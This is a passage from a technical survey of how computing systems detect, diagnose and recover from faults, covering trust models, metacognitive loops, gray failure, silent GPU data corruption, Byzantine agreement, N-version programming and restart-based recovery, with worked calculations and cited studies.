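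AWDRAT keeps these probabilities in a *trust model*, which guides later choices. If a method brings a benefit *B*, uses resources worth *C*, fails with probability *p* and does damage *L* when it fails, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*B* − *C* − *pL*. For example, suppose a fast image loader has a benefit of 10, a slow but safe one has a benefit of 7, a failure does damage of 20, and resource use is negligible. If the fast loader has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, its expected value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, so AWDRAT uses it. If a diagnosis raises that chance to 30 per cent, the value drops to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and AWDRAT switches to the slow loader.

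The designers tested AWDRAT on a military mission planner with about 30,000 lines of code. They simulated 59 attacks, some by inserting hostile code by hand and others by starting a random violation at a random moment. AWDRAT detected and diagnosed 54 of them, with no false alarms. In all five misses, the attack changed the planner's data by calling the planner's own functions when the model permitted those calls. An attacker can therefore evade a design model too by imitating permitted behaviour, although there is less room to do so. Only one of the misses was a random attack, and the designers had considered its coincidental timing too unlikely to happen.

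These results far exceed DARPA's pass mark of 10 per cent of root causes, but they come from one program and from attacks that AWDRAT's own designers simulated. An outside team then tried a much wider range of attacks, and the designers reported a result above the programme's goals without giving figures. The model also took less code than one might expect, at 448 lines, or about 2,200 with all the supporting code. One weakness is that the model of intended behaviour was partly based on observed behaviour, because the planner's architecture was undocumented and the designers had to trace the running program. AWDRAT itself could also contain errors, and *On the Formal Semantics of the Cognitive Middleware AWDRAT* (Khan, Serpanos and Shrobe, 2015) began to describe its critical parts mathematically.

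### Expectations about a system's own performance

A model like AWDRAT's takes work to write and covers only one program. Anderson and Perlis proposed a more general approach, the Metacognitive Loop, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*. In this approach, a separate layer of software *notes* that something has departed from expectations, *assesses* the problem and *guides* the system in carrying out a response.

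A system can detect that something is wrong without knowing the cause. In a DARPA race, a robot car ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect, and kept trying to drive forward. A satellite was instructed to turn toward a distant star, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, so it could no longer receive the command to turn back. No one had planned for either case, but the car could have detected a problem by checking whether it was moving when its wheels turned, and the satellite by checking whether it was still receiving signals from Earth.

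In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues argue that a small set of general responses is enough for most such problems. A system can try again, ask for help, check its equipment, make small random changes or give up on the task. In one example, a user tells a train-control program to send "the Boston train" to New York. The program picks one of several trains in Boston, and the user says no and repeats the command. The original program sends the same train again. With the loop attached, the program treats the repeated command as a contradiction and chooses a different train.

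In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, Cox and Perlis describe a later version in which a probability network links symptoms, possible failures and responses. The software calculates which failures best explain the symptoms and chooses the response with the highest expected net value.

The most detailed test is by Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*. They used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it receives a reward *r* (often zero), reaches a new state *s*′ and updates the score:

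*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here α sets how fast the program learns, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available in the new state. The program usually takes the action with the highest score, but 5 per cent of the time it acts at random to keep exploring.

The researchers put it in a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, they abruptly changed the rewards, for example by turning one into a penalty. They tried 22 such changes, 20 times each, and measured performance over the next 10,000 actions as a fraction of the best possible reward.

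| Version | Response to a suspected change | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | None beyond ordinary learning | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | After three unexpected rewards, discard everything and relearn | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | The same, but also triggered by long gaps between rewards or a lower average reward | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Sensitive detection, then 80% random actions for 2,000 steps | 0.510 |
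| Sophisticated loop | Estimate the seriousness, then either relearn or explore more for a while | 0.567 |

The best version did 7 per cent better on average than standard Q-learning, a modest gain in a very simple world. Relearning from scratch helped greatly after large changes but hurt after small ones. The sensitive detector overreacted to minor fluctuations and sometimes discarded three or four sets of learned scores in a single run. Steady exploration had the worst average but the best performance over the last 2,000 actions, 0.70 against 0.60 for standard Q-learning, so it might do best if changes were rare enough.

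Anderson and colleagues also give a condition for when the loop is worthwhile. Let *D* be the number of true detections, *V* the average value of responding to one, *F* the number of false alarms, and *I* the average loss from an unnecessary response. Ignoring the cost of running the loop, it helps if *DV* > *FI*. In the earlier example with 1,000 false alarms and 20 true detections, the value of responding to a real attack must be more than fifty times the loss from an unnecessary response. Saving an extra log file would easily meet this condition, but taking an online shop offline might not.

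*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a program that monitors the stability of its own learning, restricts that learning when it becomes unstable, and gradually restores it as stability returns. However, a system that monitors only its performance will miss any problem that doesn't affect performance, such as an intruder who copies a database without slowing it down.

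### When the health checks pass and users still suffer

Many services use a *health check*, a small request that a monitor sends every few seconds to see whether a server is working. The server may answer it correctly while real requests fail. For example, the check might need only the server's memory, while customers' orders need a disk that has stopped responding. Peng Huang and colleagues at Microsoft described such cases in 2017 as *gray failure*. In their account, its defining feature is that the applications using a component experience a failure while the component's failure detector reports that it is healthy. A processor that silently returns wrong results is especially hard to detect, because it may still answer every check on time.

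Averages can hide failures. Suppose a service has 1,000 equally active customers and normally replies in 200 milliseconds. If one customer's replies start taking two seconds, ten times as long, the overall average rises by only 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent.

The software company Atlassian ran into this problem with its project-tracking service. Its paper *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* describes a detector that compares each customer with that customer's own history, separately for each function of the service. The detector found a real slowdown that the combined figures had missed, and alerted the teams responsible. This method brings the expectation closer to what users experience, but it requires many more comparisons. With 1,000 customers and 100 functions, each round involves 100,000 comparisons, and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent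 would produce about 100 false alarms per round.

### From detection to diagnosis

After a detector raises an alarm, the system still has to find the fault that caused it. This is difficult during an outage, when many services look abnormal only because they depend on the faulty one.

In an account published by the CNCF (2026), an industry foundation for cloud software, Atlassian engineers describe a system that first detects anomalies and then groups those that occur close together in time. It uses simple statistics to flag unusual metrics, and other detectors to examine error messages and the paths of individual requests. The closeness score for a group of anomalies is the average of exp(−|*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ|/τ) over all pairs, where *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ are the times of the two anomalies in a pair and τ sets how quickly the score falls as the gaps between anomalies grow. With τ at one minute, three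 anomalies spaced 30 seconds apart score 0.53, and three spaced two minutes apart score 0.10.

Timing alone leaves too many possible causes, so the system also uses a map of which services call which. If a checkout service calls a payment service, and the payment service starts behaving abnormally before the checkout service does, the problem more likely started in the payment service. The system ranks the possible chains of cause and effect and shows engineers the evidence for each. The engineers found the map to be the most useful information for narrowing the search. They gave no figure for how often the top-ranked chain is right.

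*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Diagnose, a tool that uses a language model to find out why integration tests fail. These tests run several software components together. When one fails, the first error developers see is often just a timeout, and the cause is somewhere in the logs, which have a median of 16 files and 2,801 lines. Auto-Diagnose merges the logs in order of time and gives them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The model is instructed not to draw any conclusion if the failed component's own log lines are missing.

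Three experienced developers judged the model's output on 71 real failures and found that it had identified the cause in 64, or 90 per cent. In all seven other cases, a crash had prevented the system from saving the relevant logs. However, the standard was fairly lenient, because a diagnosis passed if either its conclusion or any of the log lines it highlighted pointed to the cause. The judges also did not own the code.

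Google began running the tool on all integration test failures during code changes in May 2025, and it has since diagnosed failures in 52,635 different tests, usually in about a minute. Only 5.8 per cent of the 517 feedback responses were "Not helpful", but 436 of the responses were reviewers' requests to fix the problem, which don't directly rate the diagnosis. Of the 81 votes from the people who wrote the code, 63 per cent were "Helpful". Ziftci and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied people are more likely to vote. The responses cover only about 0.2 per cent of the tool's runs.

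Diagnosis in live services appears to be harder. Google's tests ran in isolated environments, where developers could rule out outside causes, but a live outage can involve thousands of services and several faults at once. *AI Root Cause Analysis* (Hingel, 2026), an article from a company that sells AI tools to programmers, puts documented accuracy in production at 42 to 65 per cent. The lower figure is a 2024 result from Meta, whose tool included the true cause among its top five suggestions in 42 per cent of investigations. Models have improved a great deal since then.

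More evidence can also mislead a model. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, says an early version of its diagnostic agent once made 12 queries about a delay in a message queue. One query found the cause, but others found alarming errors in a different service, and the agent's summary named the wrong cause.

The accuracy a diagnosis needs depends on who or what acts on it. An engineer can check five suggestions in a few minutes, and saves time even if the list includes the right one in less than half of cases. At the same accuracy, a program that automatically acts on the top suggestion would mostly repair healthy components.

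## How can a system keep working when hardware or copies of its software fail?

Diagnosis takes time and is often wrong. Redundancy lets a system keep delivering correct service before anyone has found the faulty part, because other parts do the same job. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the parts fail independently. Independence is often a fair assumption for hardware that wears out, but a poor one for software.

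### Majority voting

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could keep its errors below a chosen limit if each component gave a wrong output with some probability ε. Without correction, errors accumulate, so a one-bit memory that errs with probability ε on each cycle is eventually as likely to hold the wrong value as the right one.

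His basic remedy was to give the same input to three copies of a machine and accept the majority output. Let *r* be the probability that one copy works. All three work with probability *r*³, and exactly two work with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), since any one of the three can be the one that fails. The vote comes out right in both cases, so the system works with probability

*r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³.

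If *r* is 0.99, the system works with probability 0.9997, so the chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. If *r* is 0.4, the system works with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single copy. The break-even point of 0.5 matters for equipment that nobody can repair, such as a spacecraft's computer. If a unit's failure rate is constant, its chance of still working drops below half after about 0.69 of its average lifetime. From then on, three units and a voter are less likely to be working than one unit alone.

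The formula assumes that the copies fail independently, which isn't true if, say, they share a power supply. It also assumes that the voter never fails. If the voter, like each copy, works with probability 0.99, the system works with probability 0.99 × 0.9997 = 0.9897, slightly less than the 0.99 of a single copy with no voter. As von Neumann pointed out, a machine can be no more reliable than the last component to handle its output. Engineers therefore make the voter much simpler than the units it compares, or triplicate the voter too.

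Von Neumann got around this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines. The signal counts as "on" if nearly all the lines are on, and "off" if nearly all are off. At intervals the machine shuffles the lines and takes majority votes among groups of three, which brings a bundle with a few wrong lines closer to unanimity. If the components are reliable enough, the designer can make the final error as unlikely as desired by adding lines. But if each majority vote goes wrong a sixth of the time or more, repeated voting pushes the result towards 50/50 chance.

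### Error-correcting codes

For data in storage or in transit, an error-correcting code gives protection similar to keeping three copies, with far fewer extra bits.

The code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 protects four data bits with three check bits. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 of the seven. Each covers a group of positions, and the computer sets it so that the number of ones in the group is even. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the wrong bit, 2 + 4 = 6, so the computer flips that bit back. Server memory commonly uses eight check bits for every 64 data bits, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two.

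Errors can also build up in data that nobody reads, so storage systems *scrub* their disks, periodically reading everything to check it. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study by the storage company NetApp, which found over 400,000 checksum mismatches across 1.53 million disk drives. The disk controllers had missed 30,000 of these, and only scrubbing revealed them.

### Byzantine faults

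Majority voting works well if one voter sees every output. Several computers have more difficulty agreeing when there is no central voter and a faulty computer may send different values to different recipients. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, after an imaginary army in which some generals are traitors.

Three computers cannot always agree on a reading, even if only one is faulty. Suppose A sends a reading to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B received 5 from A, but C reports having received 9. Either A sent two different numbers or C is passing on a false one. B sees the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which computer to ignore. With a fourth computer, D, B has three reports of A's reading and can take the majority.

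In general, a service needs at least 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate up to *f* faulty ones. If it has *n* replicas, a client must act after *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty replicas may never answer. But the missing replies may be from correct replicas that are slow, in which case all *f* faulty replicas are among those that answered. That leaves *n* − 2*f* correct replies, which must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

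Tolerating five faults therefore takes sixteen replicas. The client waits for eleven replies, at least six of which are correct. With a trusted voter that received every output, eleven replicas would be enough. The extra replicas add traffic. If each of the sixteen sends a message to every other, one round takes 240 messages. This helps explain why DARPA, which wanted protection against five Byzantine faults, set its target in terms of delay. Digital signatures can reduce the number of replicas needed if messages are guaranteed to arrive within a known time.

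The rule holds however the faulty replicas behave, but it does not guarantee that at most *f* of them will fail. Sixteen copies of one program share all its bugs, so a single bug could make more than *f* of them fail.

### Processors that miscalculate

An error-correcting code protects data only after the computer has encoded it. If a processor adds two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong sum with valid check bits, which is one form of silent data corruption.

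Two papers in 2021 drew attention to the problem in large data centres. In *Cores that don't count*, Google engineers reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines occasionally calculated wrongly. Meta engineers traced missing files to a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that about 1 in 1,000 of Meta's machines were affected.

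Operators run new processors under heavy load before putting them into service, a test called *burn-in*. They test the processors again later, during maintenance or in short bursts alongside normal work. Recent evidence from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, suggests that such tests miss many faulty chips. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Burn-in caught 25 per cent of the cases. Another 25 per cent appeared within two months, 10 per cent within six months and 40 per cent around a year after installation. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs.

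The tests miss these faults because the errors depend on particular operations and numbers. One GPU multiplied matrices wrongly only when the values fell within certain ranges. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs erred every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The faulty GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy chips.

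ByteDance tests its GPUs on real training work. Its diagnostic system splits a cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares their results bit by bit. Engineers first have to make the calculation exactly repeatable, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Once the comparison narrows the fault to a group of GPUs, training can resume without them while the system searches for the defective one. Zheng and colleagues say this cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour and resolved 40 incidents.

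However, a replay starts only after something looks wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a ByteDance system that checks calculations during training. One of its methods extends the idea of check bits to matrix multiplication. Suppose the first row of matrix *A* is (1, 2), and matrix *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first row of the product *AB* is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. Aegis can also calculate this total from the sums of *B*'s rows, 11 and 15, as 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If the processor had produced 23 instead of 22, the two totals would differ. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

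AI training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding alone can make the totals differ. Aegis computes the totals at higher precision and repeats the full calculation only when the difference looks suspicious. Training already performs some calculations twice to save memory, and Aegis compares those results too.

Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Fifteen of the incidents had caused no visible failure. In a separate test on eight machines with known faults, Aegis detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostics detected only two. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the diagnostics, because ByteDance had already removed the machines that failed its stress tests. Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70 per cent for such tools elsewhere.

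Error-correcting memory and offline tests can both miss hardware faults. In one reported case, a single bit flipped in a GPU's memory without triggering the error-correcting code. In another, a GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later, which shows that a restart can hide a hardware fault without removing it.

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, which would be roughly one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar rate of one every week or two in Google's clusters. The true number of incidents may be higher than eighteen, because Aegis checks only a sample of some calculations.

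### Training AI models on thousands of chips

Large AI training runs are especially vulnerable to hardware failure because the GPUs work in lockstep. After each step they exchange *gradients*, numbers used to adjust the model, so one failed GPU holds up all the others. The usual remedy is a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's state. After a failure, the system replaces the faulty machine, reloads the last checkpoint on every machine and repeats the lost steps.

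This worked well for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs and described in 2024. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training runs, cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta attributed most of them to hardware and reported that only three needed significant manual work.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. GPU memory caused 155 of its 678 interruptions, more than any other source. When a job hangs, a diagnostic tool works out which GPU the others are waiting for. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

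Silent faults were much harder to handle. Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of the interruptions, all of which engineers traced to seven machines. The investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

Restarting everything after each failure becomes impractical at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues put the average time between failures at 18 minutes, and a full restart takes up to ten. A ten-minute restart leaves eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for training. Adding GPUs makes failures more frequent and restarts longer, because reconnecting the machines takes more time.

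Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into large groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. Once repaired, the group loads the model's current state while the others carry out the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, then applies the others' combined gradient so that its copy of the model matches theirs. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time to 80 per cent. They found no significant loss of model quality, but they extrapolated that result from experiments on 256 GPUs.

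Other methods published in 2026 have been tested mainly on simulated failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) splits training among *learners* that can rejoin after a failure with slightly outdated parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed about every 26 seconds, yet the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each group of machines some of the other groups' data, so that the remaining groups can do a failed group's work. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this method took 40 to 50 per cent less time than ordinary replication.

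### Different programs with the same mistakes

ByteDance can find a faulty GPU by comparing two halves of a cluster, because two chips seldom have the same defect. This comparison is much less useful for finding bugs in the training software, because both halves run the same program and usually produce the same wrong answer.

In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed *N-version programming* to deal with this. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and takes a majority vote. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, explains that the success of redundant hardware doesn't imply this, because physical wear can affect each part independently but design faults may not occur independently in each program.

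John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

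Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the blog Shape of Code.

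Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Common teaching doesn't explain the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed, because they all involved versions from both universities.

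Avižienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment used a small problem, a casual development process and too little testing. They argued that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams worked in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that programs with different faults can fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independent failures. They also argued that the team's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. The NASA-led study used methods close to UCLA's and also rejected independence, and one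 of the critics, John Kelly, took part in it. The original experiment used students and a short program, so its exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the critics had no statistical evidence that better methods make failures independent.

Interest in the idea has revived because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if they form an obtuse triangle. Versions written in different languages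 by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped in all three experiments, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. If each of three independent versions fails with probability *q*, at least two fail together with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The predictions below are rough because they apply this formula to each experiment's average failure rate. All figures are failures per million tests.

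| Experiment | One version | Three voting, if independent | Three voting, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 1.5 | 40 |
| NASA-led study | 6,000 | 108 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 0.45 | 131 |

Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 500. The probability that the voted system fails is better approximated by *c* + 3*q*², where *q* is the probability that a single version fails and *c* is the probability that related faults make at least two of the three versions fail together. In their experiment, *c* accounts for nearly all of the 40 failures, so removing faults unique to one version would barely improve the result.

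For the AI-written programs, voting mainly protected against an unusually bad version. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting could do little to improve on a typical program, because 56 per cent of the single programs never failed, compared with 68 per cent of the groups.

Diverse programs can also be useful without a majority vote. The Airbus A310 uses two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if they disagree by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red when its two programs give different results. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on, and neither can catch a mistake that the two programs share.

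Testing cannot show whether such a system is reliable enough for the most dangerous uses. According to Knight and Leveson, the usual standard for critical systems on commercial aircraft is no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at that level for either a single program or several versions. Experiments also cannot justify assuming that the versions fail independently.

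## How can a running service recover without human help?

Voting among copies of a service cannot prevent a failure if most of them share the bug that causes it. Once the service fails, it needs to recover quickly. Most recovery methods need no diagnosis, but they leave the bug in place, so the same failure can return.

How much a fast recovery helps depends on two averages. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long the service runs before it fails, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long each outage lasts. Over *n* failures, the service works for *n* × MTTF hours out of a total of *n* × (MTTF + MTTR), so

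availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair is available 99.9 per cent of the time (1,000/1,001). Cutting the repair time to one minute raises availability to 99.998 per cent and reduces downtime from almost nine hours a year to about nine minutes. Making failures sixty times rarer would have the same effect, because availability depends only on the ratio of running time to repair time.

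In the early 2000s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford led by David Patterson and Armando Fox built a research programme called *recovery-oriented computing* on this equivalence. They considered repair time the easier of the two to improve, partly because it is easier to measure. If a system fails every 1,000 hours, observing a few failures takes months, but engineers can cause a failure and time the recovery in an afternoon.

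Users may still care whether repairs get faster or failures get rarer. Faster repairs leave them with eight or nine one-minute interruptions a year, while rarer failures leave them with an hour's outage about once in seven years. Short repairs are better for Mercury, Stanford's satellite ground station, because a satellite is overhead for only about 15 minutes at a time and a long outage can lose the whole pass. Researchers cut the station's recovery time to about a quarter by restarting only parts of its software.

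### From a retry to a standby machine

The mildest remedy is to send a failed request again. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, three attempts in a row will all fail only once in a thousand times. But retrying doesn't help if the request always triggers a bug. It is also safe only if the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If a simple payment goes through but the reply is lost, a retry would charge the customer twice, so payment systems attach a unique key to each request and ignore repeats. Programs also usually wait longer after each failure, because mass retries can overload a failing service.

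If wrong data in a program's memory is causing a failure, restarting the program clears that data. *Microreboot* (Candea, Fox and colleagues, 2004) showed that restarting a single component, called a microreboot, is often enough. In tests that injected faults into an online auction program, a microreboot took about half a second, compared with 19 seconds to restart the whole server process. On average, a full restart lost 3,917 user requests and a microreboot lost 78.

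A microreboot is worth trying first even if it seldom works. Suppose it takes time *c* and cures the failure with probability *p*, and a full restart takes time *C* and always works. Trying the microreboot first takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*C* on average, which is less than *C* if *p* is greater than *c*/*C*. With the auction program's times, the microreboot saves time if it cures more than about 3 per cent of failures, provided the system detects immediately when it hasn't worked.

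When each recovery loses few requests, a service can also tolerate a poor detector. A detector that raises 50 false alarms for every real one would be useless if each alarm caused a full restart. With microreboots, responding to all 51 alarms would lose about 4,000 requests, roughly as many as a single full restart.

Microrebooting requires that components keep nothing important in their own memory. The auction program stored users' sessions and its permanent data elsewhere, so both survived microreboots. A microreboot does not change the database, so it cannot repair corrupted records there. Memory leaks outside the application required a restart of the whole process or the operating system.

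Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, organises restarts into a hierarchy. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, so a crash in one does not corrupt the others. *Supervisor* processes only watch and restart the processes below them. Depending on its settings, a supervisor restarts only the process that crashed, all the processes in its group, or the crashed process and those started after it. If crashes exceed a set limit, such as three restarts in ten seconds, the supervisor shuts down its whole group. The supervisor above it then takes over and can restart a larger part of the program.

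Erlang's admirers often cite an availability of 99.9999999 per cent for Ericsson's AXD301 switch, or about 0.03 seconds of downtime a year. In his 2003 thesis, Joe Armstrong, one of the language's creators, traced the number to a slide presentation about one customer's 11-node system, with no record of how anyone had calculated it.

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) argues that a program should have no separate shutdown procedure. Crashing it would be the only way to stop it, and running its recovery code would be the only way to start it. Programs need recovery code anyway because power can fail without warning, and code that runs at every start gets far more testing than code for emergencies. Crashing can also be faster. A Linux machine took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but 75 seconds to restart after a crash. Crash-only design assumes that the program saves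 every important change to durable storage before reporting success, which slows normal work.

A restart discards the work in progress, but a program that rolls back to a checkpoint loses only what it has done since the last save. Saving more often reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure, but takes more time. If each checkpoint takes time *C*, the interval between checkpoints is *T* and failures occur every *M* on average, saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. Each failure loses half an interval's work on average, and repeating it takes up a further fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*). For 30-second checkpoints and a failure every three hours, about the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, the best interval is 13 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 7.5 per cent of the time.

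Rollback works only if the saved state is sound. If an error occurred before the last checkpoint, the program restores the error too. Rollback also cannot undo anything that has already left the system, such as an email or a bank transfer. Aaron Brown and Patterson dealt with part of this problem in an experimental mail server (2003). The server recorded each user's actions. It still needed an administrator to return it to an earlier state and repair it, but it could then replay the later actions automatically. If the replay changed something a user had already seen, the server added an explanation.

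*Failover* moves the service to another machine, so it can handle hardware faults that a restart cannot fix. The standby machine usually monitors a regular signal from the main machine and takes over when the signal stops. But the signal may have stopped only because a network link broke. Both machines could then accept orders, and their records would diverge. Designers prevent this by giving the main machine a time-limited right to act, which must expire before the standby takes over. If the standby's copy of the data is slightly behind, the last few changes are lost.

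Failover does not help when both machines share the same fault. The Ariane 5 rocket launched in 1996 had two identical navigation computers. The standby shut down when a number was too large for its 16-bit storage space, and the active computer shut down 72 milliseconds later because of the same error.

Kubernetes applies several of these remedies by comparing the actual state with the requested one. If an operator has asked for five copies of a program and only three are running, the controller starts two more, even if it missed the messages about the crashes. If a program keeps crashing, Kubernetes by default waits 10 seconds before restarting it, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. The method depends on the requested state being right. If an operator specifies a faulty version of the program, the controller will keep five copies of it running.

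*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that a restart doesn't fix. A new release of a payment service keeps adding data to a temporary store with no size limit. Memory fills up, payments slow down and customers' orders start to fail. Restarting the service empties the store and may restore normal speed for a while, but the store fills up again. Going back to the previous release removes the cause.

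### How many failures does a restart cure?

In 1985 Jim Gray of Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, reported on 132 software faults in the error log of a printing program. Only one was a fault that recurs whenever the program repeats the same operation. Gray called repeatable faults *Bohrbugs*, after the orderly Bohr model of the atom, and faults that disappear on a second attempt *Heisenbugs*. Heisenbugs often depend on timing, as when two processes change the same record at once. If nearly all failures were Heisenbugs, a service could recover from almost all of them by retrying the operation or restarting.

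In 2000, Subhachandra Chandra and Peter Chen found nearly the opposite. They classified reported faults in the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the GNOME desktop. Between 72 and 87 per cent were repeatable regardless of the program's environment, and only 5 to 14 per cent depended on conditions that would probably have changed by the next attempt.

Gray's log recorded failures in mature software in service, after testing had removed most of the repeatable bugs, whereas Chandra and Chen used bug reports, which over-represent repeatable bugs because users can describe them and developers can reproduce them. Restarts should therefore work better for established software than for a new release. They also help more than Chandra and Chen's numbers suggest when only an unusual request triggers a repeatable bug, because a restart restores service for everyone else even though that request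 will fail again.

A service can get past some repeatable bugs by changing the conditions before it tries again. Feng Qin and colleagues built Rx (2005), a system that rolls a program back to a checkpoint and reruns it in a different environment. For example, Rx can leave empty space around each block of memory, so that writing slightly past the end of a block does no damage. In a test on four server programs, Rx recovered from all six bugs, usually in under a fifth of a second. Ordinary restarts and reruns in an unchanged environment did not get past the repeatable bugs.

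### Continuing past an error

*Failure-oblivious computing* avoids the restart. Martin Rinard and colleagues at MIT (2004) modified a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, to add a check to every memory access. The added code discards any write outside the proper block of memory and supplies an invented value for any read outside it, so the program keeps running.

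The invented values cycle through small numbers, with plenty of zeros and ones. They have to vary because some loops end only when they read a particular value. The file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searched past the end of a block for a "/" character, and it would have searched forever if the invented values had never included "/".

Rinard and colleagues tested five programs with known memory errors: Midnight Commander, Apache, and the mail programs Pine, Mutt and Sendmail. The ordinary versions crashed or let an attacker in. Versions that stopped at the first error were secure but sometimes useless, since a single malformed message could prevent Pine from opening a mailbox. The failure-oblivious versions kept working, although the checks made some operations several times slower.

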